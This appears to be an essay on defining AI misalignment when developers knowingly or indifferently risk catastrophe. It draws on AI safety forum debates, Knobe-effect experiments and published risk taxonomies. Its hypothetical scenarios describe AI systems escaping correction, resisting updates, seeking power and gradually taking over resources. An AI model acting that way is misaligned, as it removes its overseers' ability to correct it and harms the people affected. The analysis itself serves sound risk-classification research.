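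The word "inadvertently" is harder to apply. It fits version 2 fairly well, because the developers never looked into the danger. But the developers in version 3 had accepted a 10% chance of catastrophe, so it is a stretch to say they caused it inadvertently.

Bensinger conceded that the definition would need strengthening if developers might realistically and sincerely want to destroy the world. The alignment problem would then be "too trivial", because a system that destroyed the world would do nothing terrible by its developers' standards. The same reasoning applies to developers who do not mind destruction, though he did not mention them. If the developers in version 4 have no preference about whether the catastrophe happens, it cannot be terrible relative to their preferences.

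Another difficulty is deciding which implicit preferences count. Almost any bad result is unintended if one includes what people would have wanted after enough reflection. In Bensinger's survey, one respondent asked whether "wanted/intended" referred to the deployers' current values or to their values after reflection. Another counted as unintended a future in which AI shapes human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them. People in that future would have exactly what they wanted, but the respondent reasoned that people who had reflected along a slightly different path would have disliked the result. If such cases count, misalignment could become what Großmann calls a "catch-all explanation for failure".

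Christiano raised a similar problem when he asked Bensinger about a list of cases. In one, an AI system deciding how hard to fight for its user's values accepts a risk of extinction that the user would, on reflection, consider unacceptably high. A commenter, zhukeepa, said he had classified every case as an alignment failure. Christiano would not have classified any of them that way, because people will face these problems whether or not they build AI.

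A narrower reading of "implicit" largely avoids this difficulty by counting only preferences that follow from values the developers already held when they released the system. The free repair is a convenient test of such preferences. An engineer may tell the developers what the danger is but may not argue them into new values. If they would then accept the repair because it removes the danger, the harm goes against an implicit preference.

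On this reading, the catastrophe is unintended in versions 2 and 3 but not in version 4. Arguing that the developers in version 4 would want the repair if they were wiser or kinder would bring back the hypothetical preferences that caused the problem.

### Unintended but not unforeseen

Carlsmith reaches the same classification mostly by stipulation. He calls the relation between "intended" and "foreseen" unclear in a footnote, where he considers a case that the AI researcher Katja Grace emphasised to him. In this case, a designer deploys a system despite thinking it somewhat or highly likely that the system will seek power in ways the designer does not want. Carlsmith counts the power-seeking as unintended, though not unforeseen. He says this choice "isn't particularly principled", and he is not sure that a principled one is possible.

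He does give an example of the reverse case, intention without foresight. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, intended it to play well but did not foresee its every move. If people can intend good play without foreseeing the moves, it is at least plausible that they can foresee power-seeking without intending it. The example does not prove this, because the designers foresaw good play in general and failed to foresee only the details.

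Carlsmith considers replacing "unintended" with "unwanted", which he thinks might work better for situations the designers never thought about. He rejects it as a general term because too many features of AI systems are unwanted in some sense. For example, the designers of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, might want it to play better, but people who worry about misalignment are not worried about its mistakes.

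This objection seems weaker than Carlsmith suggests. His definition of misaligned behaviour already excludes failures of skill, so weak play at StarCraft would not count as misaligned even if "unwanted" replaced "unintended". The new wording would also describe version 3 more naturally, since it is easier to say that the developers did not want the catastrophe than that they did not intend a danger they had knowingly accepted. But the definition would then depend more on distinguishing faulty objectives from other faults, and Carlsmith says he has no rigorous account of how to do that.

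He also rejects "catastrophic", because his subject is AI systems that seek power. The word is too broad, since a system can cause a catastrophe without seeking power. It is also too narrow, because power-seeking can matter before it does catastrophic damage. A system might try to gain power before its developers deploy it, or it might seek power as one of many systems, none of them dominant.

Carlsmith's choice covers version 3 at any probability, because he includes designers who think the power-seeking is highly likely. The argument from expectation, by contrast, fails when the risk rises from 10% to 99%. But Carlsmith describes the power-seeking as something the designers do not want, and he does not say how to treat designers who have no objection to it.

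### Catastrophes that happen the same way

In comments on Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a simple distinction based on intent. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, roughly human-level abilities, kills everyone, the people who turned it on either wanted that to happen or did not.

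Byrnes finds the distinction useful because people new to the subject often assume that AI could kill everyone only if someone deliberately used it to. He says they keep assuming this even after he tells them 25 times that he means something else. Krueger objects that "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable, and replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

It is unclear how to classify the developers in version 4, because "did not want" has two meanings. "I didn't want it to rain" usually means that the speaker wanted it to stay dry, but it is also literally true of someone who did not care about the weather. The developers in version 4 were indifferent to the catastrophe, so they "did not want" it only in the literal sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similarly loose standard when it calls a chatbot that threatened a user misaligned because the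 chatbot produced outputs "no one intended". Outputs can meet that standard even if nobody had a preference about them.

Byrnes later spelled out the literal sense, suggesting that "accident" be read as an incident that the people who ran the AGI code did not specifically intend and desire. The catastrophe in version 4 clearly fits, since the developers do not desire it. Byrnes said he would use the word for every bad outcome of unwanted AGI behaviour, "regardless of how grossly negligent and reckless people were".

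In the same discussion, Byrnes moved from asking whether people wanted the outcome to asking whether they wanted the system's behaviour. He illustrates the difference with a war. The generals of two countries each tell an AGI to help them win, accepting that it will kill enemies and some bystanders. Together, the two systems kill everyone. Nobody wanted that outcome, but each system was doing what its generals had asked. He calls this neither an accident nor misuse.

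Krueger thought the war example weakened the distinction, since it would be odd to say the designers intended everyone to die. He suggested thinking of intentions as "incomplete specifications". On this view, the generals' instruction to win the war may leave open how many deaths they would tolerate, so there may be no complete intention to check the result against. The same is true of a company that tells its system to earn money and never considers what the system should not do. Byrnes accepted that some cases are unclear but regarded them as edge cases. He thought that if an AGI seeks power and kills everyone, its behaviour is clearly unintended.

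Bensinger extended this argument to a would-be dictator who builds an AI system to seize power but fails to align it. The system then causes a disaster the developer did not intend. Bensinger counts this as an accident despite the developer's terrible intentions. In Bensinger's view, those intentions do not matter if the developer is completely unable to carry them out, and the disaster will look basically the same as any other accident.

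If that is right, indifference should matter even less than malice. The argument is that if developers cannot steer a system, it will do the same thing whatever they want, and that catastrophes that happen in the same way belong in the same category. On this argument, the catastrophe counts as misalignment whether the developers were careful, indifferent or malicious.

The first step nearly defines what it means to be unable to steer a system, and it suggests a test: whether the same system would behave differently if its developers wanted something else. If the careful developers in version 1 had released the same system as those in version 4, it would still have escaped. The difference in attitude explains why the company took the risk, but it doesn't explain why the system resisted correction.

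Suppose that in version 5 the developers want a catastrophe, but the system would have escaped and caused one whatever they wanted. The developers get what they want by luck, without controlling the system. Strictly applied, the test counts a catastrophe as misuse only if the system caused it because its developers wanted it to, so, surprisingly, this one is not misuse. Bensinger might not go this far, since his dictator fails to achieve his goal while these developers succeed.

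The second step is easier to dispute because two catastrophes can happen in the same way and still need different remedies. Careful developers would probably adopt a better alignment technique if one became available, but developers indifferent to the risk might not, especially if it delayed the release. A new technique could therefore save the company in version 1 but go unused in version 3.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the technique would have worked in both cases if the developers had used it. In version 3, it would have produced a system that did what its developers wanted, and they did not want a catastrophe. The would-be dictator might have succeeded if he had used it. This reply is a good reason to call the unsteerable system misaligned, but not to think that better technique is all that careless developers need.

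Bensinger had another reason for looking at the system rather than the people. When a commenter proposed calling these cases "recklessness", Bensinger worried that researchers would search their own minds, find no thoughts that felt reckless, and conclude that the risk was low. He also worried that they would argue about people's psychology instead of examining the AI. This counts against the arguments from expectations and implicit preferences too, since both depend on what was in the developers' minds.

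### Developers who would accept the catastrophe

The main objection to the arguments from expectation and preference is that they apply better to developers who are indifferent to the risk than to those who are indifferent to the outcome. They work because most careless people would rather survive. The argument from expectation can be extended to version 4, since someone can expect to survive without caring whether they do, but it then shows only that the catastrophe would surprise them.

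One reply is that hardly anyone is truly indifferent to the outcome. A company that releases a system for revenue needs customers to pay it and owners to spend the money, and human extinction would leave it with neither. Commercial developers who claim not to mind a catastrophe have probably not thought about what it would do to them. The reply is weaker for catastrophes that spare the developers or happen long after they have been paid.

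The argument is also weaker for people who would accept AI replacing humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invite-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. The symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, according to the article's newsletter version, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

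These people are poor examples of version 4, because they care which outcome happens. Someone who hopes for a worthy successor would presumably be appalled if a system killed everyone to make paperclips. If they built that system by mistake, the result would be unintended for the usual reasons. If they built a successor they considered worthy and it replaced humanity as planned, they would belong in version 5.

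Similarly, the forum post *Alignment and succession* is open to the possibility that replacing humans is "objectively optimal", but says that many versions of the idea are obviously bad and that people should think very carefully before making irreversible changes. The post also describes something closer to version 4: AI researchers achieve their goal of creating powerful AI, whether or not doing so is objectively correct, and the AI then achieves its own goal of taking over.

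*The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats support for AI replacing humanity as one way to resolve the tension people feel about building dangerous AI. It describes other justifications as more popular, including that the risk is not that high and that it is better if "the good guys" develop AGI. The first resembles the thinking of developers who dismiss a warning, and the second could persuade developers to accept the risk. The post also suggests that dwelling on the bad side of human life can make replacement seem "less tragic, or even positive". Someone who sees replacement as less tragic is on the way to not minding it, and someone who sees it as positive may come to want it.

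None of this shows that a developer in version 4 has ever released a dangerous system. Attending a symposium or writing a forum post is very different from running an AI company, and people who say they accept extinction may never have faced a real choice that tested that belief.

If such a developer did exist, the best argument for calling the harm unintended would be that the system did not do the job they gave it. People can be indifferent to humanity's survival and still want their product to answer customers, write software or trade shares. If the system pursues something else instead, they did not intend that, whatever they think about the deaths. In the release example, the system also escapes correction, and even developers who do not mind a catastrophe probably wanted to be able to update their product.

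The argument fails if the system causes the catastrophe by doing its job. Suppose the developers tell it to earn as much money as possible by any means, and it kills people who get in the way. Developers who are indifferent only to the risk could still say they never meant it to go that far. The developers in version 4 could not honestly say this, because they had no limit in mind.

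## The argument that indifferent developers choose the harm

The developers in version 3 believed their system had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they decided to release it. Some writers object that words like "accident" obscure that decision. The strong form of this objection is that the developers intended the catastrophe, so it should be classed as misuse. A weaker form is that they knowingly took the risk, so "accident" misdescribes what happened.

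Only the strong claim would mean that the catastrophe was not an alignment failure. Someone who accepts the weaker claim can still say that the system did something its developers did not intend, and that the developers deserve severe blame for letting it happen.

### A buyer who accepts a bad future

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, starts from definitions that depend on who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI system wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but an error caused it.

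Grace then describes Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. The system will determine whether his business thrives or struggles, which will change his life. Bob suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. She thinks he probably won't hesitate to buy it, just as businesses don't hesitate to use petrol vehicles even when the people involved sincerely expect climate change to be a massive catastrophe in the distant future.

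The systems gradually accumulate resources and influence. Their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually put every resource in the universe into many thriving 21st-century businesses, leaving nothing of value.

Grace sees misalignment here because the strange values that win belong to the AI systems. She also sees misuse, since this future came about only because people like Bob knowingly chose it. Bob preferred it to a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well. The outcome may even have been an accident by the technology's makers or by legislators, who let the decision fall to him.

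In Grace's view, the outcome depended on both Bob and the AI. If Bob had cared enough about the distant future, he would not have bought the system, and an aligned system would have helped his business without taking everything else. She calls this "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy".

The example is a good argument against sorting catastrophes into mutually exclusive categories. Anyone who estimated the risks of misuse and misalignment separately and added them would count Bob's future twice. The example also shows that knowing consent does not make a system aligned, because Bob deployed the system to help his business and it pursued something else.

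The example is less convincing as evidence that Bob wanted the worthless future, and Grace's definition of misuse requires that he did. His purchase barely affects whether that future happens. Suppose a thriving business is worth 10 to him, losing the human future is worth −1,000,000, and his purchase makes that loss more likely by one in a billion. His expected loss from buying is only 0.001, so he buys the system even though he dreads the future such purchases lead to. Grace stipulates that Bob prefers the worthless future with a thriving business, but nobody could infer that from his purchase, because he never got to choose between the two futures.

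Developers whose own release might cause the catastrophe do not have this excuse. If the developers in version 3 valued the future as highly as this Bob does, a 10% risk would give them an expected loss of 100,000, far too much to justify for revenue worth 10. Their release of the system is therefore stronger evidence that they give the catastrophe little weight than Bob's purchase is that he does.

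### Choosing a package

The strong claim needs an argument that leads from choosing to intending. One version goes as follows:

1. Rational people compare whole outcomes, including any side effects they consider important.
2. The developers in version 3 compared revenue with a 10% risk of catastrophe against no revenue and no added risk, and they chose the revenue with the risk.
3. People intend everything in the package they choose.

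It follows that the developers intended to run the risk, and perhaps that they intended the catastrophe if it came.

In *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Rozeboom (2015) finds it clear that a fully rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it. He finds this puzzling because a rational person should consider important side effects when deciding, and it is hard to see how something can count in a decision without becoming part of what the person decides to do.

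The third premise is the weak one. A cancer patient who chooses chemotherapy, knowing that their hair will probably fall out, does not intend to go bald. People who choose an option choose everything they expect to come with it, but they intend only the parts that made it worth choosing. The same is true of the developers in version 3.

The argument better supports the weaker claim, provided that claim says only that the developers chose to expose other people to a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saying that they chose the catastrophe is an overstatement, like saying that someone who drives home drunk has chosen to crash.

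In Version 2, the developers dismissed the warning and never compared the two packages, so they did not knowingly choose the dangerous one. They may still be negligent, or close to wilfully blind if they avoided the comparison on purpose.

### Whether a known risk can be an accident

Krueger argues for the weaker claim. He expects companies to deploy AI systems negligently and recklessly, without properly accounting for the harm to third parties. He thinks this happens by default with any technology that could do great harm to third parties, unless regulation prevents it. He also thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, meaning it comes from incentives and competition among many actors, and compares it to climate change.

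Krueger objects that calling such a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who researched, built and deployed the technology. He thinks they should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did. Good intentions don't excuse them, and neither does failing to predict exactly how the system would go wrong.

He doesn't think "misuse" is right either, because it suggests that people with malicious aims got exactly what they intended. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to trade some existential risk for a large personal benefit. This closely fits version 3.

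Krueger replied to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident", but this is less decisive than it sounds, because a side effect is usually something people expect to happen. If a factory pours waste into a river, nobody would call the pollution an accident, because it is a known side effect. If the factory stores explosive chemicals carelessly and blows up, most people would call the explosion an accident, even if the owners had known it was possible. Climate change is like the pollution, while a system with a 10% chance of escaping is more like the badly stored chemicals.

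Krueger's slogan describes an industry better than it describes one developer, because competition can turn a known risk into something close to a known side effect. If fifty companies each release a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 99.5%. Each company can truthfully say that it did not expect its own system to cause one, but a regulator who watched all fifty releases and did nothing should have expected at least one.

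Several commenters were thinking of cases more like the explosion. John Wentworth wrote that he associates "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody reduced, which he believes is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, who led Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and also blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounds more forgiving to him, since it suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

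Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but he worried that people who hear the word "accident" may think developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

Seb Farquhar suggested that Wentworth and Krueger were not really disagreeing. On his reading, an obvious harm can be an accident if nobody was negligent, but Krueger's scenarios involve negligence and so belong between accident and misuse. This reading does not fit the Boeing example, where people use the word "accident" and still hold the company responsible.

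Byrnes agreed with Shah that people can be blameworthy for accidents. He imagined a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare from friends and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. He also pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu replied that people who work in road safety are moving away from the word "accident" because it suggests that the driver did not see the crash coming and is not at fault. By Coutu's account, he and Byrnes agreed that an accident is unintentional but disagreed about how far the word reduces blame.

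This is mostly a disagreement about blame, so it gives little support to the strong claim. Even Coutu, who wanted to avoid using the word for sloppy AI safety measures, did not argue that sloppy developers intend the harm.

Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, recalled that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines an accident as, roughly, an unplanned and undesired loss. People in aviation use the word in much the same way, even though aircraft makers know that crashes sometimes happen and take that risk very seriously. The catastrophe in version 3 fits this definition. Version 4 is less clear, because the developers did not plan the loss but had no desire to avoid it.

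### Recklessness and other substitutes

A different word might keep the distinction without the connotation. The commenter Shmi proposed "disaster", but Bensinger pointed out that deliberately using AI to kill many people would also be a disaster.

Evan Murphy proposed "gross negligence" or "recklessness", which are more informative and already legal terms. Bensinger rejected this proposal because developers would not feel reckless. He thought "accident risk" might be better because it is vaguer, and that its main fault was sounding minor, since people also call breaking a plate an "accident". Murphy then suggested "catastrophic accident risk".

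Bensinger may well be right about how developers would react, but their reaction would not show that "recklessness" is inaccurate. Someone who drives at twice the speed limit may feel in control and still be reckless. His other concern, that the word shifts attention from the AI to the developers' psychology, matters more to engineers who want to find the fault in a system than to a regulator, who may need to know whether a company ignores warnings.

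No choice of word is likely to be neutral. A commenter called Dagon argued that the line between accidental and negligent is always somewhat political. If people start using a different word, others will correctly see it as a claim that particular organisations are imposing the risk on everyone.

The choice also affects which remedies people consider. David Johnston observed that solving the alignment problem seems to address accidents but not structural risk. To reduce structural risk, he thought it was more important to understand which actions are dangerous and stop people from taking them.

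Bensinger had explained the distinction as whether or not the developers intended the bad outcome. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that they sought the outcome, or merely that it was a known or predictable result of their behaviour. Philosophical and legal tests of intention differ on much the same question.

Krueger added that "unintentional" would probably be a better term than "accident" in most cases, so he seems to reject the strong claim himself. He and Byrnes disagree about what "accident" implies, but both would say that careless developers do not seek the catastrophe.

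### The chairman who does not care

Krueger also told Byrnes that people who say "accident" often proceed as if they meant that nobody foresaw or could have foreseen the result. This is a claim about ordinary usage, and experimenters have studied the closely related question of whether people say that someone caused a side effect "intentionally".

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read about a vice-president who tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment as predicted. The other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

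Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. In both stories, he knew what would happen and did not care.

Knobe then tested a military story on 42 people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, knowing that this will put the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire and that some will die. He says he doesn't care at all what happens to them and only wants to take the hill. In this version, 77% of participants said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. In another version, where the order took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he did so intentionally.

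Participants also rated blame for the harms and praise for the benefits from 0 to 6. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4. Knobe suggested that people are quicker to assign blame than praise, and that this might explain why they are quicker to call a side effect intentional when it is bad.

Larger studies have found the same pattern, now known as the Knobe effect. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people. The project tested 28 published findings, and only about half held up. On a seven-point scale of intentionality, people gave the harm an average rating of 5.34 and the benefit 2.17. The gap was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's experiment.

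Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the question to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of these, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the benefit intentional. After adjusting for other characteristics, the gap was 10.7 percentage points wider among people in managerial positions than among non-managers. So managers, who make this kind of decision, are if anything more inclined than other people to call the chairman's harm intentional. This comparison was exploratory and would need confirming.

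*Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, an Iranian study by Rasouli Manesh, did not find the effect. It tested eight stories about harm and eight about help on 416 university students, with 26 students per story. That sample should have been large enough to detect a gap as large as the one in Germany, and Knobe's military experiment had even fewer people per story. The different stories, language or population are more likely explanations than the sample size. The effect is well established for the chairman but may be less dependable for other indifferent people.

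### Acting intentionally without an intention

The percentages depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe ran the chairman story again with 63 people. He asked some whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 87% said yes. He asked others whether it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment, and only 29% said yes. For the story about helping, the figures were 20% and 0%.

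This result matters for definitions of misalignment that rest on the developer's intention. It suggests that most people would agree that "the developers did not intend the harm" but reject the claim that "the developers caused the harm unintentionally". Ordinary speakers therefore seem to notice the ambiguity that Duff's account exposes in the word "unintended". However, the groups were small, and only 32 people answered about the harm.

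Critics doubt that even the higher figure shows what people think "intentionally" means. The philosophers Adams and Steadman argued that if someone says the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, listeners will assume the speaker is excusing him. People may say "intentionally" just to avoid giving that impression.

Knobe tested this by asking 77 people about a sentence that did not contain the word "intentionally". He reasoned that when people do one thing "in order to" achieve another, they do the first thing intentionally, since it would be odd to say that someone tripped in order to get a beer. On a scale from −3 for "sounds wrong" to +3 for "sounds right", participants gave an average of +0.6 to the statement that the chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits. The matching sentence about helping averaged −1. The difference is evidence against Adams and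 Steadman, but an average of +0.6 shows only mild approval of the sentence and does not suggest that people were confident the chairman acted for that reason.

Offering participants more answers changes the result further. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* describes experiments in which participants could choose from several descriptions of what the person did. They distinguished between bringing about a side effect "knowingly" and doing so "intentionally", and rarely chose "intentionally", even for immoral actions. Many people who said yes to Knobe's question may therefore have meant only the weaker claim that the chairman knew what he was doing and went ahead.

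Another possibility is that the two stories lead people to answer different questions. Four experiments in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) support this explanation. People take the question about intentional helping literally but interpret the one about intentional harming in a fundamentally different way. The psychologist Sean Laurent makes a similar argument in research described by the University of Illinois.

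The German survey also shows that people can assign blame without calling a harm intentional. On a scale from 1 (no blame) to 6 (the most severe blame), people who said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally gave him an average of 5.3, while those who said he did not do so intentionally gave him 3.7. Calling a catastrophe unintended therefore does not clear the developers of blame, though it may make people somewhat more lenient towards them.

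People also distinguish side effects from harms that serve as a means. Klein and colleagues found that 71% of participants thought it permissible to redirect a train so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 17% thought it permissible to push a man in front of a train to save five. In another pair of scenarios, the difference was much smaller (64% and 53%). These cases involve saving lives, so they are weak evidence that people would excuse a company that puts people at risk for revenue. But they suggest that people do not treat every foreseen harm as if the person causing it had aimed at it.

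### From the chairman to the developer

The chairman knows that the harm will happen, whereas the developers in versions 3 and 4 think it has a 10% chance of happening. Knobe's result therefore applies better to a developer who is certain of catastrophe than to one who accepts the testers' figure. If the vice-president had warned of a 10% chance of harming the environment, and the harm had then happened, fewer people might have said that the chairman caused it intentionally.

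People are more willing to say that the chairman knew his programme would harm the environment than that he knew it would help, even when the outcome is very unlikely. This finding concerns knowledge, so it does not settle whether people would call an unlikely harm intentional. *Harm to Myself is not Intentional* (Nakamura, 2015) examined how probability and causal structure affect judgements of intentionality. Its title suggests another reason for caution, since a catastrophe that kills everyone also kills the developers who released the system, while the chairman's programme poses no such danger to him.

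The chairman is also most like the developers in version 4, because he says he does not care at all. Those in version 3 would be sorry about the catastrophe. The developers in version 2 do not believe the warning, whereas the chairman never questions what the vice-president tells him. A high percentage in his case is not evidence that people would judge the developers in versions 2 and 3 the same way.

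Other features of an AI catastrophe might make people more willing to call it intentional. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports that people's willingness to attribute intentions to a group also depends on whether the side effect of its actions is good or bad. This is relevant because companies usually make release decisions collectively.

The severity of a harm may also affect whether people call it intentional. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde found in 2017 that legal experts ascribe more intentionality to an action when its side effects are very bad than when they are somewhat bad. *Not as Bad as Painted?* offers the less troubling explanation that this may be a form of the Knobe effect compatible with legal criteria for intention. If severity has its own influence, people might say that developers caused human extinction intentionally partly because extinction is so bad, which would make their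 answers a poor guide to what the developers had in mind.

Researchers have studied responsibility for AI more than intention. According to *How Humans Judge Machines*, delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. In separate experiments on moral violations involving AI, participants blamed developers more than anyone else involved. A technology company should therefore not expect the public to excuse it because the machine did the damage. But these findings do not show that people think developers intend what their systems do, since people also blame others for negligence.

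Even a perfect experiment on AI developers would not determine how researchers should define misalignment. Knobe himself says that ordinary language is not the final authority on whether a side effect is intentional. A definition that followed ordinary use of "intentionally" could also, oddly, treat harms and benefits differently when the developer had the same attitude to both. If an indifferent company released two unpredictable systems, and one caused a catastrophe while the other happened to cure a disease, the company might have caused the catastrophe intentionally but not the cure, although it steered neither system.

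Ordinary usage still matters in writing for the public. If a company read a warning, went ahead anyway and caused a catastrophe, readers who are told it did so "unintentionally" may feel that the writer is making excuses for it. It would be clearer to say that the company knowingly risked the catastrophe but did not aim at it.

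## Where published risk classifications put the indifferent developer

A company that knowingly risks a catastrophe without intending one does not fit well into any list of AI risks that includes only accidents and misuse. Some classifications give such companies their own category. Others sort risks by what someone expected to happen, by which remedy would help, or by the harm alone.

### A separate category for indifference

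Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms from AI by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. They model their decision tree on the fault trees that safety engineers use, whose branches cover every case. They admit that covering every case doesn't make a classification useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

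The tree applies once AI has harmed a society. For the release example, the questions and answers are:

1. **Is a unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating the technology?** Yes, since one company built and released the system. If not, the harm would fall under "diffusion of responsibility".
2. **Do the creators expect a major impact on society?** Presumably yes, for a company selling advanced AI. If not, the harm would be "bigger than expected".
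3. **Do they expect a substantial risk to society?** The developers in versions 3 and 4 do, because they believe the 10% figure. Those in version 2 dismissed the warning, so the catastrophe is "worse than expected".
4. **Do they intend the AI to harm anyone?** The developers in versions 3 and 4 do not, so the result is "willful indifference". Those in version 5 do, and the harm counts as weaponisation by criminals or by a state.

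Critch and Russell use "willful indifference" for cases where creators allow widespread harm as a side effect of a main goal such as profit or influence. This description fits version 3 well, but the name fits version 4 better. The tree does not separate the two versions because none of its questions covers whether the creators would have preferred the harm not to happen.

Critch and Russell don't define "intend", but their decision tree limits what it can mean. Every developer who reaches the fourth question already expects a substantial risk. If expecting that risk counted as intending the harm, no developer could be classified as willfully indifferent. Critch and Russell must therefore mean something closer to aiming at the harm.

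Because of the order of the questions, a catastrophe can count as "worse than expected" even if the developers wanted it. Developers who put its probability at one in a million, for example, do not expect a substantial risk.

#### The story of X-corp

Critch and Russell illustrate willful indifference with a story about a technology company, X-corp, whose automated system tries out changes to its product to gain users. The system learns to make users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that there are too few checks on whether users benefit, but there never seems to be a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One employee arranges an outside audit, but the auditors find no fault, because the system is too opaque to analyse and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible. X-corp keeps growing and harming its users.

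X-corp's managers resemble the developers in version 2 more than those in version 3. Nothing in the story shows that they believed the complaints, so a literal answer to the third question would put X-corp under "worse than expected". Critch and Russell illustrate that category with a quite different case, in which a company releases an email assistant that gradually teaches people to distrust each other. It takes years for everyone to notice the pattern, and the makers wish they had asked users how they were feeling.

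The two stories suggest a way to divide version 2. If the developers read the warning and sincerely thought it was nonsense, the catastrophe was worse than they expected. If they avoided investigating it because the answer might be expensive, they behaved like X-corp, and "willful indifference" seems the better category.

Critch and Russell conclude from the story that inventing methods for building safe AI is not enough, because companies can ignore them. They want professional codes, regulation and political pressure to make such methods standard, much as food and drug companies must accept continual scrutiny. They also want AI systems that people can interpret, so that "morally indifferent creators" have fewer opportunities to ignore harm.

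#### Several creators, no single intention

Critch and Russell first ask whether the creators are a unified group, because several creators may not share an intention. They criticise an earlier taxonomy, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for assuming a shared intention. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes.

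The same problem would arise if many AI companies' systems together caused a catastrophe. Some of the companies might have dismissed the danger, others might have accepted it, and a few might not have minded. The developers would have had no single intention, and the catastrophe would fall under the tree's "diffusion of responsibility" category regardless of what each company intended.

Willful indifference can occur with or without misalignment, so it is not a type of misalignment. In versions 3 and 4, the system escapes correction, which its developers did not intend. But a company could sell a system that does exactly what it was built for and pollutes a river as a known side effect. That company would be willfully indifferent, and its system would be aligned with the company. Anyone estimating the probability of alignment failure therefore has to decide case by case whether to count willful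 indifference.

### Expected and unexpected outcomes

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, including Critch and Russell's. It classifies each risk by what caused it (a human, an AI system or something else), when it arose, and whether it was intentional. A risk is intentional if it results from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. The repository's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative), gives the same rule.

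Slattery and colleagues developed their scheme from Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which separates dangers that people create "on purpose" from those they create "by mistake". Version 3 fits neither description, since the developers did not release the system to cause a catastrophe but knew how likely one was. The repository's rule avoids this problem by treating foresight as decisive, as Sidgwick did, regardless of what anyone wanted.

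In version 2, the developers thought there was no danger, so the catastrophe was unexpected and therefore unintentional. In versions 3 and 4, the answer depends on what "expected" means:

- If an outcome is expected whenever someone foresees it as a real possibility, the catastrophe is intentional in both versions.
- If an outcome is expected only when someone thinks it likely, the catastrophe is unintentional at 10% and intentional at 99%.

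The second reading is closer to ordinary English, but it gives an absurd result in version 5. Those developers released the system to bring about the catastrophe, yet the catastrophe would count as unintentional because they gave it only a 10% chance. The first reading avoids this but makes "intentional" very broad. A carmaker that knows some of its cars will crash would count as causing those crashes intentionally.

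Slattery and colleagues ask whether the entity pursuing the goal expected the outcome, and that entity can also be an AI system. If the system in the release example escaped as part of a plan, a coder could record the catastrophe as an intentional act by AI, whatever the developers expected. Another coder could focus on the decision to release the system and record a human cause.

Of the coded risks, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional. Descriptions of the other 30% left the intent unclear or covered both possibilities. The most common combination, at 18%, was a human intentionally causing harm after deployment, followed by an AI system doing so unintentionally, at 14%. Intentional acts by AI systems made up at least 8% of the risks, so the 35% coded as intentional did not all come from misuse.

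These figures show how the risks are described in 74 frameworks, not how likely the risks are. The coders followed those descriptions rather than inferring intent themselves. One person coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

The summary of Critch and Russell's paper shows how much detail the coding loses. It lists both intentional and unintentional risks from the paper, but none with unclear intent. If the coders included willful indifference, they must have coded it as either intentional or unintentional, although Critch and Russell created the category to separate it from both intended and mistaken harm.

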